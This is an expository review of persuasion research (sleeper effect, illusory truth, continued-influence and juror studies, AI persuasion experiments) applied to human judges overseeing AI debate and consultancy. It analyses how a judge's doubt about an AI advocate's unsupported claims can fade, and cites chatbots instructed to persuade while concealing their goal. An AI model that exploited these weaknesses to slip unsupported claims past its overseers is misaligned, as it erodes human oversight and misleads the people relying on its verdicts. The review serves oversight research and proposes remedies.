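Hovland and Weiss adopted the dissociation account, in which a person can still name the source if asked, but the arguments come to mind without it when the topic comes up. Schacter's students had memories of this kind, since they could usually name a fact's source when the experimenters asked. Dissociation also explains why the effect went away when Kelman and Hovland reminded people of the source in 1953. It does not explain why the order of message and cue should matter, because if the link between them simply weakens with time, it should weaken whichever came first. Pratkanis and his colleagues acknowledge that the account could be repaired by supposing that a late cue forms a weaker link to begin with.

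Pratkanis and his colleagues prefer a third account, differential decay, in which the message and the cue act like two opposing communications. Both lose influence over time, but the cue loses it faster. They drew the idea from work by Miller and Campbell (1959), who gave people two opposing messages in a row. The second had more influence soon afterwards, and the first had more influence later. A cue that comes before the message works differently, because people argue with the message as they read it and so store the message and the doubt together.

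Differential decay fits the awkward 1951 finding because it holds that the cue's effect on opinion fades while the memory of seeing the cue remains. Someone could describe the editor's note accurately and no longer be influenced by it. If this account is right, it is a problem for oversight, because a judge might remember exactly which system claimed that the patients had moved away and still lean towards believing the claim.

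The account is easy to fit to results after the fact because nobody has measured the two rates of decay separately. Kumkale and Albarracín see little practical difference among the three accounts. When a person cannot report a cue, the usual memory tests don't show whether the memory is gone or the person only needs a better prompt.

### A worked example of differential decay

Invented numbers show how two fading influences can add up to a growing one. Suppose that an advocate's argument is worth +10 points on some scale of belief and loses half its influence every 8 weeks. The judge's reason for discounting it is worth −9 points and loses half its influence every 2 weeks. The net influence after *t* weeks is then:

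net influence = 10 × ½^(*t*/8) − 9 × ½^(*t*/2)

| Week | Argument | Discount | Net influence | Share of the argument's influence that the discount removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 8.4 | −4.5 | 3.9 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.1 | −2.3 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 8 | 5.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 | 11% |

The argument's net influence grows almost fivefold, peaking at about 4.9 points around week 5, even though the argument itself is never stronger than it was on the first day. Net influence grows because the discount fades sooner than the argument does. After the peak, little of the discount remains, so net influence falls along with the argument's own influence.

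The last column measures drift, which continues throughout, even between weeks 4 and 8, when net influence falls. A researcher who tested the judge only at weeks 4 and 8 would see belief decline and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Whether influence rises depends on the initial sizes of the argument's effect and the discount, and on how fast each fades. If the discount also had a half-life of 8 weeks, the net influence would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 by week 8, and the discount would still remove 90 per cent of the argument's influence. If the discount started at only −2 points, the net influence would fall from 8.0 to 4.9 over the same period. Influence rises at first only if the discount's size divided by its half-life is greater than the argument's size divided by its half-life. In the main example, these figures are 4.5 and 1.25.

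So the judges whose belief is most at risk of rising over time are those who heavily discounted a strong argument. Losing the discount would have little effect on a judge who barely applied one, because that judge was persuaded from the start.

### What 72 data sets show

Kumkale and Albarracín combined the results of 72 separate data sets from 24 reports to estimate the size of the sleeper effect. They included only experiments that measured agreement at least twice after the message. The table gives the average change between the two measurements in standard deviations, with the range that probably contains the true value.

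| What people received | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 72 |
| Message with a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 | 47 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 | 17 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 | 13 |

Agreement with discounted messages rose slightly over time, but it rose just as much among people who had seen no message. Kumkale and Albarracín therefore found only a relative sleeper effect overall, not an absolute one. The match between the two increases is uncertain because the estimate for people who saw no message comes from only 425 participants.

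The researchers also ruled out a pattern that can look like a sleeper effect. A disliked speaker can push people away from a position, and their agreement then rises later simply because they drift back to where they started. In these experiments, people who received a discounting cue started 0.19 standard deviations above people who had seen no message, so the cue had not completely cancelled the message even at the beginning.

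The average result is less reassuring for oversight than "no absolute effect" suggests. Distrusted messages did not lose influence, as they would have if they had faded in proportion to trusted ones, and the gap between the two shrank by 0.29. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* summarises another meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which found that a credible source makes a difference of 0.35 to 0.42 straight after a message. Together, the figures suggest that roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the difference had gone by the second measurement, although this estimate is rough because they come from different collections of studies. People's distrust of a source may therefore stop protecting them even when their belief in its message never rises.

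#### Late warnings and careful readers

The average combines experiments with very different results. Agreement hardly changed when the cue came before the message, whatever the other conditions. When the cue came after the message, the change depended on how much people had thought about the message. Agreement rose by 0.24 if they had read it more than once, 0.26 if the topic affected them personally and 0.25 if they already knew a lot about the topic. These increases were significantly larger than the 0.08 among people who saw no message, so Kumkale and Albarracín count them as absolute sleeper effects.

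Careful readers are the most vulnerable because arguments leave a lasting impression only on people who think them through, while a doubt such as "the source is unreliable" takes little thought and may leave little behind. Two experiments outside the main comparison fit this explanation. Mazursky and Schul (1988) had some participants imagine driving an advertised car and write down their thoughts about each argument for it. Their agreement later rose by 0.59, while it fell by 0.26 among participants without these instructions. Priester and colleagues (1999) found a rise of 0.61 among people who enjoy effortful thinking and a fall of 0.17 among people who do not, but the groups were too small for either change to be clear. A conscientious judge who works through an advocate's case before hearing the rebuttal may read it much as the more thoughtful participants did.

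Discounted messages also gained more influence when they had persuaded people less at first, as expected from the worked example. Kumkale and Albarracín admit that this may partly be a statistical necessity, because a group that scores low on the first measurement by chance will tend to score higher on the second.

The kind of cue seemed to matter too. The average rise was 0.22 for disclaimers saying the message was false, and 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. But every disclaimer came after its message, while most of the sources came before. When an untrustworthy source came after the message, the rise was 0.09, and it was no longer clear that disclaimers differed from sources. For a judge, an advocate making a claim is like an untrustworthy source, and an opponent's rebuttal is more like a disclaimer.

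In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the cue, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered it. This is weak evidence that memory plays a part. In ten of the 11, fewer than 10% of people remembered the cue, so the comparison covers a narrow range. People also tended to remember the cue less well in the experiments that gave it last, so the order could explain both the poorer memory and the larger rise in agreement.

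The length of the delay made no difference, although the experiments ranged from under an hour to many weeks. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that over longer periods people forget the arguments as well as the source. Differential decay would also produce no simple trend if the effect rose and then fell at different speeds in different experiments. A judge therefore cannot assume that drift takes months to begin or that it gets steadily worse.

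#### How far to trust the estimate

In these experiments, the median group that received a discounting cue had 27 people, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably. The mean year of publication was 1979, and 88 per cent of the groups consisted of university students. Kumkale and Albarracín looked for signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished and found none.

A more serious problem is that the headline figure of about 0.25 is based on very few messages. It comes from ten data sets that combined a late cue with a topic that affected the readers personally. Nine of them used materials from Gruder and his colleagues, and eight of those used the article about the four-day week. Pratkanis and his co-authors had already warned that this article might be unusually well suited to producing the effect, since Gruder's team failed to produce it with a message about turning at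 red traffic lights. The Pratkanis team's own computerised experiments covered dozens of topics and found a much weaker effect.

Also, in 96 per cent of the data sets, people read arguments for only one position, with a short reason for doubt before or after them. This resembles consultancy more than debate, where the judge reads a full opposing case. People should remember more of a rebuttal with its own arguments than of a two-line note from an editor. They might therefore remember the rebuttal for as long as the claim it answers, but none of these experiments tested this.

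### Weak arguments from people one trusts

All the explanations so far assume that people remember a message's arguments better than its source. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento question this in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (2017). They note that many middle-aged Americans would remember that Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, while very few would remember what he said about prison reform. If people remember the source better, a different sleeper effect should be possible, in which they at first reject a credible speaker's weak arguments, then forget how weak the arguments were and come to agree with the speaker.

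To test this, the researchers invented a student party with one leaflet about its proposals and another about its candidates. Half of the 215 students in the first experiment saw strong proposals, such as higher pay for campus jobs, from inexperienced candidates. The other half saw weak proposals, such as spending unused tuition fees on banquets for the student government, from impressive candidates. The students rated how they felt about voting for the party from −5 to +5, and on average they were neutral. The researchers then asked them questions about either the proposals or the candidates, and measured their opinions again after 45 minutes of other tasks.

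| | Change after thinking about the proposals | Change after thinking about the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals, weak candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| Weak proposals, strong candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |

Over time, students' opinions moved towards whichever part of the material they had been thinking about. Those who had focused on strong proposals became more favourable despite weak candidates, which is the familiar sleeper effect, and those who had focused on strong candidates became more favourable despite weak proposals. The order in which students read the leaflets made no difference, although order had mattered a great deal in the experiments by Pratkanis and his colleagues.

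A second experiment, with 74 students, found the same two increases when the researchers directed attention during the reading. Each leaflet contained four pieces of information. Students who had concentrated on the proposals later recalled, on average, 2.7 of the proposals and 0.9 of the facts about the candidates, while those who had concentrated on the candidates recalled about two of each. Differences in recall statistically accounted for much of the change in opinion, but the data also fitted the reverse explanation, so students may partly have recalled whatever suited the opinion they had already reached. A third experiment found the same pattern with another topic and a two-week delay.

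These results are evidence against any fixed rule that doubts fade before arguments. In the first experiment, students who thought about the weak candidates became less favourable to the strong proposals over time, so their discount grew. In the second experiment, students in the same position kept their initial opinion. A judge's discount may therefore depend on whether the judge was thinking about the speaker or the case. A judge assessing an argument on its merits will naturally think about the case.

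The new kind of sleeper effect also suggests a different danger for oversight. A judge may learn that an AI system is usually right, then catch it making a poor argument and reject the conclusion. Weeks later, the judge may remember the system's good record and its conclusion, but not the flaw. Remembering the source then makes the judge more likely to accept the conclusion they had rejected.

Some researchers now build the fading of a source's influence into their methods. *The continued influence effect and situation models* included a 45-minute break in its experiment so that the direct effect of the source's credibility would disappear before the test, and cited Albarracín and colleagues for the length. The student-party experiments support this only in part, because the candidates' influence grew over 45 minutes among students who had been thinking about them.

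### Headlines that begin with "Shocking!"

More recent experiments use online news instead of leaflets, and the discounting cue may be a warning label or a style of writing that readers distrust. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes the sleeper effect as a risk for labels on fake news. People who see a false story again without its label may no longer connect the two and may believe the story.

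In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a sensational opening word such as "Shocking!" or "Warning!" makes readers suspect poor journalism and so acts as a discounting cue. Petrova (2025) describes their five experiments in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*. In the first, 503 participants in China rated how much they believed health headlines, such as one saying that smoking may cause lower back pain. Those who saw the headlines with a sensational opening believed them less than those who saw them without one. After 54 days everyone rated the headlines again without the openings, and belief had risen among those who had first seen the headlines with them.

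The second experiment found the same rise after two weeks. In the third, participants read a short article under each headline, and belief in the sensational versions still fell at first and rose later. In the fifth, the result also held for related statements that had not appeared in the headline. Across the five experiments, the initial drop and the later rise were both medium-sized and well above the average in the older research.

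The rise in the first experiment may not have involved memory. Participants judged a headline first with an off-putting word and later without it, so they may just have been reacting to what was on the screen. Repetition could also have contributed, because people tend to find a statement truer when they have met it before. The researchers used only true headlines, to avoid misleading anyone, so participants who came to believe them were correcting excessive doubt, whereas the judge in the drug trial would be losing a doubt that was justified.

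The fourth experiment addresses part of this problem. Before the second rating, Zhou and his co-authors reminded some participants of the original headline, including its sensational opening. Belief rose among these participants too. Forgetting and dissociation can't easily explain this, since the reminder put the cue back next to the claim. The result also conflicts with what Kelman and Hovland found in 1953. It fits differential decay better, because on that account a reason for doubt can lose its force even when a person sees it again. However, "Shocking!" is a weak reason to doubt a health claim, and readers may have decided that it had never been a good one. A judge who remembers that an advocate offered no evidence has a much better reason for doubt, which remains just as valid in week 5.

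## Can a rejected claim keep its influence even when its source is remembered?

A judge in week 5 may remember that an advocate said the patients had moved away and still rely on the claim. Forgetting the source is only one reason a rejected claim can keep its influence. The claim can also seem truer because the judge has read it several times, come to mind more easily than the objection to it, or explain something that nothing else explains. Mock jurors often use evidence soon after a trial judge has told them to ignore it, when they almost certainly remember both the evidence and the instruction.

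### Repeated statements seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements, half of them false. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list, in which some statements are repeated and others are new. They rate the repeated statements higher on average, although repetition adds no evidence. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, as reported in *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021).

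The most widely accepted explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn to associate ease with truth because the two often go together in everyday life. This association misleads people when the person repeating a statement has a side to defend.

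Knowing that a claim is false only partly protects people from its influence. Udry and Barber (2024) report in their review, *The illusory truth effect*, that repetition raises belief even in claims that are implausible or that contradict what people already know. Henderson and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted after researchers warned participants about it or told them which statements were false.

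Debate transcripts contain a lot of repetition. The advocate for the drug may say in an opening statement that the patients moved away, then say it again in a reply. The opponent has to restate the claim to attack it, and the judge may write it down when explaining the verdict. By then the judge has seen the claim four times and knows exactly where it came from.

### The effect shrinks over a month

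If source forgetting caused the illusory truth effect, the effect should grow with time. People who forget that they read a statement in an experiment could credit it to a more trustworthy source, such as a newspaper or a teacher. Under the fluency account, the effect should shrink, because the ease that comes from a recent reading wears off.

Henderson and colleagues tested this by following the same people for a month. They analysed ratings from 567 British adults, who began by sorting 64 obscure trivia statements into topics such as geography or sport. The participants then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did the same a day, a week and a month later, with different statements each time.

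| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was still detectable after a month but had lost about four fifths of its size, whereas source forgetting predicts that it should grow. The result also conflicts with the 2010 meta-analysis, which found that delay made no difference. But that analysis mostly compared separate studies with different participants and tasks, and those differences could have hidden a decline. Earlier experiments that varied the delay directly disagreed. One found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, while another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. The month-long study is stronger evidence than either, but the time course is still not settled.

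The study shows that familiarity alone makes a claim seem more credible, and that this effect is largest straight away. It doesn't show that judges are safe from source forgetting, because the participants had no particular reason to distrust the trivia and so had no distrust to lose when they forgot where they had read it. Repetition is therefore mainly a danger to the verdict, while the transcript is still on the screen, and source forgetting is mainly a danger later. A judge who returns to the same subject every week could face both, because each new debate can make an old claim familiar again.

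Judges have one advantage over these participants, because their job is to assess accuracy. Asking people about truth on the first reading can weaken or remove the effect, which is why the researchers gave participants a sorting task instead. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, confirmed that the effect is absent when people first read statements with accuracy in mind, whether they are exposed to a lot of advertising or a little. However, a judge concentrates on the claims that seem likely to settle the question, and may read past a remark about patients who moved away without asking whether it is true. Repetition can still make a claim like that more believable.

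### Repetition can make the speaker more credible too

In the cases discussed so far, remembering the source at worst failed to help the judge. It could also do harm if repetition improves the judge's opinion of the source. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this possibility.

In the first experiment, 90 participants saw 40 statements from 40 different people, and half of the statements were repeated. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible. In the second experiment, 65 participants also judged new statements from the same people, and they gave more credence to those who had earlier made repeated statements. The third experiment, with 180 participants, left out the initial truth ratings, and the effect did not appear. In the fourth and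 largest, with 435 participants, the effect appeared regardless of what participants did while learning who said what. That result suggests the effect is probably real, but its absence in one of the four experiments is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

Suppose a judge hears the same AI system in case after case, and it makes the same background claims each time. As the claims become familiar, they seem truer, which makes the system look reliable. The judge therefore gives more weight to whatever it says next, including claims the judge has never heard before. The judge has begun to treat the system's word as evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 1, although nobody has checked any of its claims. Remembering that a new claim came from this system then adds to the claim's influence.

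The experiments tested repeated statements, which is not quite the same as hearing one system often. Participants also had to tell dozens of speakers apart, while a judge has one or two. In a debate between copies of one model, both sides might gain credibility equally, which would favour neither but would make the judge less cautious towards both. A consultant argues unopposed, so any gain in credibility would help only the answer it defends. Knowing that a system must defend an assigned side might cancel the effect, but a judge would have to remember this each time the system sounded familiar.

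### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect occurs when a claim still affects people's reasoning after they have understood a correction of it. Psychologists usually demonstrate it with an invented news story. The best-known version, by Johnson and Seifert, is about a warehouse fire.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the procedure, in which participants read 10 to 15 short messages, one after another, that tell the story of a fire as it unfolds. An early message implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. Participants then answer questions about the facts of the story and about what probably happened. They are not asked directly whether they believe the withdrawn claim, but they might be asked what could have caused the explosions, an example from *Does explaining the origins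 of misinformation improve the effectiveness*. For comparison, some participants read the claim with no correction and others never read it.

People usually rely on a claim less after it is corrected, but often still more than people who never encountered it. Many participants attribute the explosions to the flammable chemicals even though they can report, when asked, that the story retracted that detail. Similarly, a judge in week 5 could say that the advocate had not supported its claim about the dropouts, yet still reason as if few patients had left because of side effects when asked whether the drug was safe for longer use.

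#### A correction that does not come to mind

One explanation, described in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, is that people hold both the claim and its correction in memory, and the two compete for retrieval. A question about the fire automatically brings the flammable liquids to mind, but recalling the correction takes effort. If people fail to recall it, they answer from the claim alone.

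As in the dissociation account of the sleeper effect, the judge could recall the objection if prompted, but a debate on a new question doesn't prompt the judge to do so.

#### A gap where the explanation was

According to the other account, people build a mental model of an event in which causes and consequences fit together, and withdrawing the cause of the fire leaves a gap in that model. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, explain that such gaps are uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong model to an incomplete but correct one. Experiments that offered a replacement cause support this. When the story said that arson had caused the fire, participants relied on the flammable liquids explanation much less, and sometimes not at all.

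On this account, a judge might be fully aware of the objection and still use the claim. In the drug trial, the judge knows that patients left and wants to know why. The advocate's answer, that they moved away, is the only one on offer. An opponent who says only that this answer has no support leaves the judge without an explanation. The opponent would do better to offer a rival explanation backed by evidence, but often the records are out of reach and an honest opponent can only say that nobody knows. A judge could write down "reason for leaving unknown" to fill the gap, although the warehouse experiments did not test whether an explicit unknown works as well as an alternative explanation such as arson.

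The gap account also suggests that a false explanation is more likely to keep its influence after being rejected, because other beliefs depend on it, than a false detail that explains nothing, which should be easy to drop. Advocates offer explanations because explanations persuade, so many of the claims a judge rejects will be the kind that last.

#### Dead fish and unreliable reporters

The two accounts are compatible, but for years the evidence for the second was indirect because nobody had measured people's mental models. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, published in September 2026, measured them in 435 participants. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemical waste, and another later said that no evidence supported this. After each of these statements, participants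 answered nine questions about what they thought was going on. After the 45-minute break, they rated how much they agreed with various claims, such as that the company should take responsibility.

Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of misleading people. Some participants learned this just before reading the reporter's statement, and others only after reading it and answering the questions about it.

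When participants knew about the reporters in advance, the accusation and the retraction each had less effect if it came from an unreliable blogger. Reliability mattered about equally for both. When participants learned about the reporters afterwards, neither reporter's reliability made a detectable difference. At first, an accusation from a reporter they knew nothing about had convinced them about as much as one from the reliable journalist.

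Participants' understanding of the story after the retraction predicted how much they later relied on the accusation, as the gap account implies. Among those who knew about the reporters in advance, their understanding before the retraction predicted this reliance to a similar degree. This suggests that they kept the old version of events alongside a new one.

The findings count against retrieval as the whole explanation. Participants who learned late that the reporter was unreliable still learned it well before the test, so they could have used the information but apparently did not. Nobody tested their memory for it, though, so they may have failed to recall it. The experiment also used only one story. Because everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, it shows what makes the accusation's influence larger or smaller, but not how much influence remained compared with never having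 read the accusation.

In an ordinary debate or consultancy, the judge can know before reading anything that the speaker may be defending a wrong answer, and the experiment suggests that knowing this early keeps a claim from gaining lasting influence. This fits the sleeper-effect experiments, in which doubts raised after the message tended to fade. But judges can learn some reasons for doubt only after they have read the claim. The judge reads the claim about the dropouts before the opponent points out that it has no support, and may learn only in a later case that the advocate had quoted the trial report selectively.

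### Corrections that work

A rejected claim does not always keep its influence. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants formed an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were mundane, such as that he liked to sing in the car, but one was damaging. In the first experiment, which had 301 participants, it said that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. A later statement withdrew the damaging one for some participants. In two of the experiments, those participants ended up thinking as well of John as people who had never read anything bad about him, while in the other the withdrawn claim continued to influence their impression.

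One explanation is that the listed behaviours were unrelated, so retracting one left no gap in a larger account. The researchers had tried to link the accusation to the rest of the list by adding a statement that fitted it, for example that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. The effect still did not appear reliably, so a loose thematic connection may not be enough for a retraction to leave a gap that matters.

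Other studies the researchers review suggest that corrections fail when a claim agrees with what people already believe. In an experiment by Thorson, an allegation that a political candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon still hurt the candidate after it was corrected, but only among participants who supported the other party. Retracted diagnoses of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect people's views of a patient. A judge who already thinks the drug is safe would therefore find the advocate's claim harder to give up than a judge who doubts that it is. The contrast between the findings on fires and those on impressions of people also suggests, more tentatively, that a judge may drop a false accusation against one of the debaters more easily than a false account of why a result occurred.

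The wording of a correction also matters. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports that, in its invented news stories, a withdrawn claim had less influence when the correction restated it, and readers remembered the correction better. Although repetition makes claims seem truer, repeating a claim with a reason to reject it evidently has a different effect. An opponent might still worry that restating a claim to rebut it will backfire, but several studies have failed to replicate such an effect, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*.

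### What courts have learned from telling jurors to disregard evidence

Courts have long relied on people to set aside things they remember. When a witness mentions evidence that the rules exclude, the judge usually tells the jury to disregard it and continues the trial. Many lawyers doubt that this works. The American judge Learned Hand said that following a related instruction, to use evidence for one purpose but not another, was a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

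Psychologists have tested instructions to disregard evidence on mock jurors, who read or hear about an invented trial and give a verdict. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors might comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. If one side contested a piece of evidence and the judge allowed it, the objection could make matters worse by giving that evidence extra prominence.

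The legal scholar David Sklansky thinks the pessimism has gone too far. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), he lists 33 studies with conflicting results. In one from 1973, an instruction completely removed the effect of learning about a defendant's earlier conviction. In one from 1959, mock jurors who heard that a defendant had insurance awarded higher damages after the trial judge told them to forget it. Sklansky also criticizes several studies for comparing jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who never heard the evidence, which tests whether an instruction works perfectly. Testing whether it works at all requires a group that heard the evidence without the instruction. Most of the studies also left out deliberation, although jurors who discuss a case tend to follow instructions better and remind each other to ignore the forbidden evidence.

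#### The reason given

Jurors may use forbidden evidence because they cannot put it out of their minds, or because they see no good reason to. A 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers helps separate these explanations. Mock jurors learned of a wiretap that pointed to the defendant's guilt, and the trial judge told them to disregard it. They did so when they heard that the recording was unreliable, but less consistently when they heard that the police had obtained it illegally. Both groups had the same evidence in memory, so memory can't explain the difference. An illegally obtained recording can still be accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a motive to use it.

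An experiment by Fein and colleagues in the same year is even closer to a debate judge's position. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe how a defence lawyer's objection invited mock jurors to ask why the prosecution had brought up the evidence. Jurors who became suspicious of the motive gave verdicts like those of jurors who had never heard the evidence. A judge's main reason for discounting an AI advocate is a similar suspicion about why it is making its argument.

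Giving people reasons to disregard a claim does not always help them do so. In a 1995 experiment by Pickel, mock jurors disregarded an earlier conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal grounds for excluding it. Jurors may learn from a legal explanation that the evidence breaks a rule without getting any reason to think it is misleading.

In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) tested 1,432 Americans on a theft case and found that the effect depended on the evidence. Hearing about the defendant's criminal record never made guilty verdicts significantly more likely, but hearing an unauthorised wiretap made them much more likely. The researchers then tried four remedies against this kind of bias, including a reminder of why ignoring such evidence matters for a fair trial. They also offered some participants a bonus for matching the majority verdict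 of people who had not heard the evidence. The remedies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Sandberg and colleagues tested a package of four remedies: the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motive, the trial judge explained why the evidence was of little relevance, and jurors both promised at the start to disregard anything inadmissible and gave advice to future jurors on how to do it. In a trial with 624 participants, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction alone as with the package. That result only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and the four experimental groups did not differ significantly overall. The inadmissible evidence, an old conviction, had no detectable effect on verdicts, as in the experiments by Engel and colleagues. The package may therefore have made jurors more lenient in general instead of helping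 them remove a bias.

Mock trials show that a rule such as "give no weight to unsupported claims" is likely to fail with a judge who privately finds a claim convincing. That judge needs to see why the claim is unreliable. But mock trials last minutes, so they can't show whether a good reason for doubt still reduces a claim's influence after five weeks.

### Matching the remedy to the route

The table lists the ways a rejected claim can keep or regain its influence. Most of the remedies come from experiments with trivia, news stories and mock trials, so applying them to judges of AI arguments is an inference.

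| How the claim survives | What the judge still remembers | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The judge forgets the source | The claim, but not who made it | A record that ties the claim to its speaker |
| The doubt fades faster than the argument | The claim and perhaps its source, but the doubt has lost its force | Going back over the reason for doubt, since naming the source may not be enough |
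| Repetition makes the claim familiar | The claim, and possibly its source and the objection | Assessing the claim's accuracy on first reading |
| Repetition makes the speaker seem credible | The claim and the speaker | Rating a system only on claims that someone has checked |
| The objection does not come to mind | The claim at once, and the objection only after a prompt | An objection that restates the claim, and a prompt to recall it |
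| Rejecting the claim leaves a gap | The claim, its source and the objection | A better-supported explanation or, failing that, a note that the cause is unknown |
| The judge finds the claim convincing despite a rule against using it | The claim, its source and the rule | A reason that shows why the claim is unreliable |

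## Do people discount AI arguments at all, and how long does AI persuasion last?

A discount can fade only if the judge applied one. Suppose that in week 1 the judge believed the advocate's claim that the patients had moved away. By week 5 the judge might remember who made the claim and still rely on it. Neither better memory nor a written record of the speaker would help, because the judge never saw the speaker as a reason for doubt.

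Most evidence on whether people discount AI arguments comes from experiments on political opinions. People hardly discount an argument just because an AI wrote it, but they often discount it by about half when they learn that the AI is trying to persuade them. The effect of AI persuasion usually shrinks over weeks or months, but researchers have mostly measured this in people who started with little or no discount that could fade.

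### Knowing that the author is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

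Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, it rose almost exactly as much as with no label and about one point less than with the human label, a gap that could easily be chance. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Older participants were an exception, as their support rose about three points less when they thought the author was an AI rather than a human.

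Although this was a good test of the effect of AI authorship, it was a weak test of whether people discount arguments from an AI they distrust. The label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. They also chose policies on which few people had firm views. The main reason to discount an advocate is that they would make the same claims even if the claims were false, and nothing in the label suggested this about the AI.

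Conversations give a similar result. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. The two versions were equally persuasive immediately afterwards, with still no detectable difference five weeks later. If people had discounted the AI's arguments at first and then forgotten their source, the version identified as an AI would have been less persuasive at first and then caught up.

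Other studies have found that AI labels lower people's ratings of a text. Gallegos and colleagues list earlier work in which people preferred human authors for news, public health messages, appeals for donations and social media posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. These findings are compatible with the results on persuasion, because people's ratings of a political message don't reliably predict how much it persuades them. A judge could rate an AI's argument as less credible and still be persuaded by it.

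Discounting AI arguments also helps little if people discount the wrong claims. The Debrief reports on an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

People may even be less likely to resist persuasion when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed was either an AI or a person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. On the differential decay account, arguing with a message while reading it also helps the reader's doubts about it last.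 A judge who doesn't argue back would lose that protection, although in a debate the opposing system supplies some of the counterarguments.

### Knowing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated knowing that an AI wrote the content from knowing the AI's purpose. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to defend a named position and conceal its goal.

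Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with the AI notice, but only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The AI notice probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of every group knew this when asked afterwards, and 29.5 per cent of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

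A vague warning can work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), telling people that the AI was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28 per cent.

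People discount an AI's arguments when they have a reason to, but the AI still influences them considerably. Some of that influence may be justified, since a biased speaker can still present sound evidence. The experiments don't show whether people discounted the right parts. A judge needs to ignore unsupported assertions while accepting correct calculations, and a 48 per cent drop in overall persuasion could come from partly discounting both to the same degree.

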